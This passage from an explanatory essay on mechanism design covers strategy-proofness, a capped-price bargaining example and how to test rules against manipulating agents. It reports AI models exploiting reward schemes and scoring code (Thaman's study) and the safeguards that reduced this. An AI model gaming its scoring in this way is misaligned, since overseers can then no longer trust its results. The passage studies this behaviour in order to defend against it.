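A fairly simple learner would too. About 11 truthful auctions are enough here, by the same standard that required 75,000 elections with each ballot for the Borda lie, which is also non-obvious. The auction counts as NOM because its rules also allow rivals who want both units, even though this bidder never meets one. An agent that knew only the menus couldn't be sure that the lie ever helps, even if it were perfectly rational, but an agent that keeps records will soon know more than the menus.

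Full rationality is also a fixed level, and assuming it can overestimate the agents. A mechanism that works well only if everyone finds a complicated equilibrium may work badly with agents that can't find it. Börgers and Li suggest that a designer may want outcomes that don't depend much on how clever the participants are.

### Designing for agents of unknown ability

The safest approach is to choose rules under which agents can't gain from manipulation at any level of ability. Strategy-proof mechanisms meet this standard for manipulation within their own rules, and a posted price also requires very little reasoning from the agent. But few mechanisms are strategy-proof. For a buyer and seller who must both agree to trade and receive no subsidy, the only strategy-proof mechanisms are posted prices.

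Börgers and Li propose a compromise, in which an agent may need a belief about what others want but never about what others believe. In one of their examples, the designer sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose the maximum is $8, the seller's cost is $2, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. The seller does best to ask $6, which gives a 40 percent chance of a sale, compared with 20 percent at a fixed price of $8. She only has to estimate the buyer's value and trust him to accept a good price. The result still depends on her judgement, but much less than in an auction where each side tries to guess the other's bid.

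Agents under a reward scheme have no private value to report, so the nearest equivalent of strategy-proofness is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Thaman did this by removing files the models didn't need, protecting the scoring code and checking intermediate steps. The overall exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). These changes, unlike a proof, stop only the exploits that someone thought of, and Thaman expects them to help less as models find subtler exploits.

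Where no guarantee is available, a designer can test a mechanism by training agents to manipulate it, as Holliday and colleagues did with voting rules. A successful attack proves that the mechanism is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that a particular learner didn't succeed with the information and training it had. The manipulator should therefore have more information, more practice and a longer optimisation horizon than the designer expects real agents to have. The cycling scheme would probably have looked safe if it had been tested with a network that received credit only for same-day rewards.

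Small tests can also miss rare failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent, or 13,000 exploits in a mechanism that runs a million times.

A designer can also repeat the tests whenever the agent changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, calls for tests tied to an exact model version and repeated on a fixed panel over time. It proposes this as a research agenda and doesn't show that it catches problems. Thaman's results suggest that the panel should include hard tasks, because some models exploited only those.

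Retesting is expensive if the designer wants to notice small changes. To detect reliably that an exploit rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, she would need about 2,300 runs of each version. At Thaman's cost of $5 to $50 per run, that is between $11,500 and $115,000 per version. A company that deploys its own agent can at least decide when to retest, but an auctioneer usually can't, because bidders don't have to announce when they switch models.
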